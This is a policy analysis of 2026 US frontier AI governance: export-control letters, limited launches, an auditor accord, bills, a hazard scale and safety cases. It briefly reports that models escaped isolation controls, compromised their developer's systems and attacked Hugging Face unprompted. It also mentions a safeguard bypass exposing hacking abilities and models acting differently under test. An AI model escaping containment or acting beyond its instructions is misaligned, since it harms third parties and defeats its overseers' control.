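On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody late that evening.

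Commerce didn't publish the letter at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities. If so, the government acted on a third party's warning rather than a failed scheduled test. The worry was about safeguards as well as capability, since the same model with sound safeguards would have been much less alarming.

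Export law was poorly suited to this worry because it concerns who receives something. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept access to Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it, if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* classifies the measure as an export ban under international trade, which is accurate but an odd category for an AI safety rule.

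The letter's legal basis was also untested. It relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software isn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

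On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, including American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but didn't address an exemption for Fable 5. Giving defenders access first makes sense for the same reason Glasswing did.

Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Without a published standard, other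 developers could learn from this episode that the government might cut off access to their models too, but not what they would need to fix.

### GPT-5.6 and later decisions

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as the second letter. It had planned a general launch but started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the limited release as a response to pressure and says the federal government vetted the partners. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later.

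The June order gave agencies until the start of August to design its voluntary framework, so OpenAI was following a procedure that officials were still designing. The NSA could hardly have applied a finished threshold either, unless it had completed the classified benchmark well before the deadline.

The clearest use of a written capability threshold came on 7 August, when OpenAI decided to restrict internal work with its unreleased Astra model. This decision came earlier in the model's life than any of the restrictions on release.

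In October the Chinese developer Moonshot intervened earlier still, by removing cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This matters most for models with downloadable weights. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Filters on a company's servers don't protect downloaded copies, but those copies still lack the removed knowledge until someone restores it. For the biology model Evo, restoring such knowledge took less than a month.

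| Date in 2026 | Decision | What triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Its own judgement, outside the thresholds in its policy |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A legal duty that the government created at its discretion |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | A government request |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some internal work with Astra | A threshold in its own policy |
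| October | Moonshot removes cyberattack material from training | Its own choice about the training data |

### The part played by standards and compute rules

Neither the companies nor the government cited an ISO standard, NIST's AI framework or a compute threshold as a reason for these decisions. Such rules may still have influenced them. Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, and the practices it certifies, such as recording risks and naming who decides, may have helped the company act quickly on its test results, though nobody outside the company can tell whether they did.

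OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, a month before it previewed GPT-5.6, to explain how its practices fit compute-triggered laws, including California's law and the EU Code of Practice. The framework contains risk tiers for cyber offence and lists ISO 42001 among the standards that informed its approach. The laws therefore helped bring cyber offence into an official company document. OpenAI may well have used the same tests to show officials what GPT-5.6 could do, but it attributed the limited launch to the government's request.

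NIST, as an agency, had a small documented role. The June order directs officials to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, about the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The NSA's director makes the final decision on where the threshold lies, and the order doesn't name NIST among those to consult on it. The order uses a benchmark to measure ability directly, instead of using training compute as a proxy.

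### Licensing in practice

In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in the legal publication Lawfare that all this amounts to a "de facto AI model licensing system" (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). He makes the case at more length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his account, no single step created a licence, but the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

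People with quite different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary system of approval before release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the models were released. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

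The description is almost literally true for Anthropic, since Commerce demanded a licence. The order's disclaimer didn't forbid this, because it applies only to the section on frontier models, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. For OpenAI, the argument depends on what would have happened if it had refused. Nobody knows, but refusing would have seemed risky to a company that had just watched a rival lose its two newest models.

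The best argument for discretion is speed, since a letter can take effect the day it arrives, while ordinary rulemaking takes months or years. Suppose Commerce had needed 18 months to write a rule for models like Fable 5. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of software task that models can complete would have doubled five times, a 32-fold increase. By then, the rule might describe abilities that every hobbyist had. Conner himself accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

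But the argument from speed doesn't justify secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Some of the benchmark should be secret, because a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train for the test, but the procedure could still be public. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their tests classified and publish an evolving compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face a review. A compute threshold would be useful here as a first filter, followed by better tests.

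A public screen wouldn't be easy to write. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations calls defining the term the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. This difficulty is a reason to revise the definition often, but not to withhold it from the companies it applies to.

Secrecy also makes the government's motives hard to check. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Transformer suspected that the June letter had more to do with this feud than with hacking. The GPT-5.6 request is some evidence against that, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the government and still had to limit its launch. However, the request to OpenAI came before release, while the order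 to Anthropic removed products people were already using. If the government published its threshold, outsiders could see whether it treated equally capable models the same way.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking. Conner worries that officials could use such discretion to, for example, secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, but with mandatory disclosure and court review. This seems a sensible compromise, since a judge can review a restriction after it takes effect without delaying it.

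It is also unclear, according to Conner's Lawfare article, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI depends on voluntary access to American models, so the answer could determine how much it can test.

### Auditors by the end of the year

The government's next step was more public and focused less on capability. On 29 September, President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

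These are mostly generic controls of the kind ISO/IEC 42001 requires. They apply to a company regardless of what its latest model can do, and they could help ensure someone reads an alarming test result. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and without a standard, an auditor can check only whether a company follows its own rules. Amodei writes that the accord also encourages steps similar to placing evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see more than an auditor who visits once a year.

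### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the administration's current approach. Both bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

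The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, which would fix the timing problem in the June order and the EU Code. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If such a law had been in force in July, OpenAI might have had to compensate Hugging Face.

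The draft would also let CAISI, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". According to Hashim and colleagues, this is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI progress. Amodei's outline for legislation also includes speed limits. Such limits are attractive for hazards that grow quickly, because slower growth gives regulators more chances to test before an ability becomes dangerous. If models improved 32-fold, for example, testing after every doubling would cover four intermediate stages that testing only at the start and end would miss. However, a limit on growth requires a reliable measure of capability, and nobody has agreed on one.

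The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and that delay makes discretion look attractive. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so the government could act in the meantime.

### A scale of hazards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal with no named author, objects that AI has no common measure of danger. It proposes hazard levels for AI, modeled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would together define the levels and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would check them against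 real incidents and publish them within six months.

The scale would set safeguards independently of the company, which neither ISO nor NIST has done. If it had existed in April, Anthropic could have looked up the safeguards required for a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and OpenAI and Commerce could have done the same in June. The scale also covers loss of control, so it could accommodate autonomous replication, which the June order leaves out.

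The comparison with nuclear material is limited because inspectors can weigh radioactive material, while a model's abilities can be much harder to find. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and its abilities can change when someone gives it better tools or more computation. Biosafety is a closer comparison, since experts have to judge how dangerous an organism is from incomplete evidence and sometimes revise their judgment. But a model can become several times more capable in six months, which a virus doesn't usually do.

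The proposal also needs to distinguish hazard from risk. It would assign safeguards by hazard level, but it also promises that "the riskier the model", the stronger the protections. Two copies of the same model have the same abilities and so would share a hazard level, but a copy that is free to download creates far more risk than one behind good filters. A scale based on ability is the right way to decide who must take precautions. The proposal's second element, a team of federal examiners inside each leading company with full access to its models and facilities, should check whether those precautions are enough.

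The third element would require documented risk assessments and independent tests before AI is deployed for high-risk military and intelligence work. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties. These rules depend on how a system is used, as they probably should, because the same targeting error does more harm in some uses than in others.

| Proposal | Generic controls | Capability triggers |
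|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal clearinghouse for software flaws | Classified cyber threshold, with voluntary access |
| September accord | Safety teams, auditors and internal-control standards | None in the December deadlines |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification | Approval before release for advanced models |
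| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies and liability | Safety standards for models and limits on growth |
| Hazard-level proposal | Federal examiners and duties for defence contractors | Safeguards matched to hazard levels |

The accord is the only one of the six that consists mainly of generic controls and the only one with deadlines that companies have to meet within weeks. Generic controls, such as hiring an auditor, are easier to arrange than agreement on when a model is dangerous.

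### Safety cases and a pause

In September OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as organised, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" for use in a particular setting. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. A company making one has to show why the steps it took are enough, not just that it completed a checklist.

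For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't cause serious harm outside its training environment. The company would then need evidence for supporting claims, such as that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch it trying, and that staff could stop it in time. Writing the argument down makes it easier to see how small doubts add up. If the argument had five independent parts that all had to hold, and the company was 98% sure of each, it could be only about 90% sure of the whole (0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.90).

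OpenAI had recently seen such a claim fail. In the Hugging Face incident, testers had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and the models got around controls that were supposed to isolate them. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. A safety case that assumed the isolation would hold would have been wrong, but a reviewer could have asked what evidence supported that assumption.

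A safety case is generic in form, since a company can write one for a lift or a language model. But it becomes harder to make as a model becomes more capable, even if the framework sets no capability threshold. While a model is bad at hacking, the company can argue that the model couldn't escape if it tried. Once that is no longer true, the company has to show that its controls work. Making the argument at the training stage also covers hazards that arise before any customer uses the model. The question of who decides whether a system is "acceptably safe" remains open. If the developer decides, a safety case has the same gap as the developer's other policies.

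On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This was the company's own decision, as with Mythos Preview in April. The pause doesn't require anyone to establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so it avoids the ambiguity the company encountered in its biology tests. It also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

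Pausing a model's release can't prevent harm the model causes before release, as OpenAI's July incident showed. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, and it calls this wait an experiment. Two weeks is long enough for many quick tests, but not for a laboratory trial.
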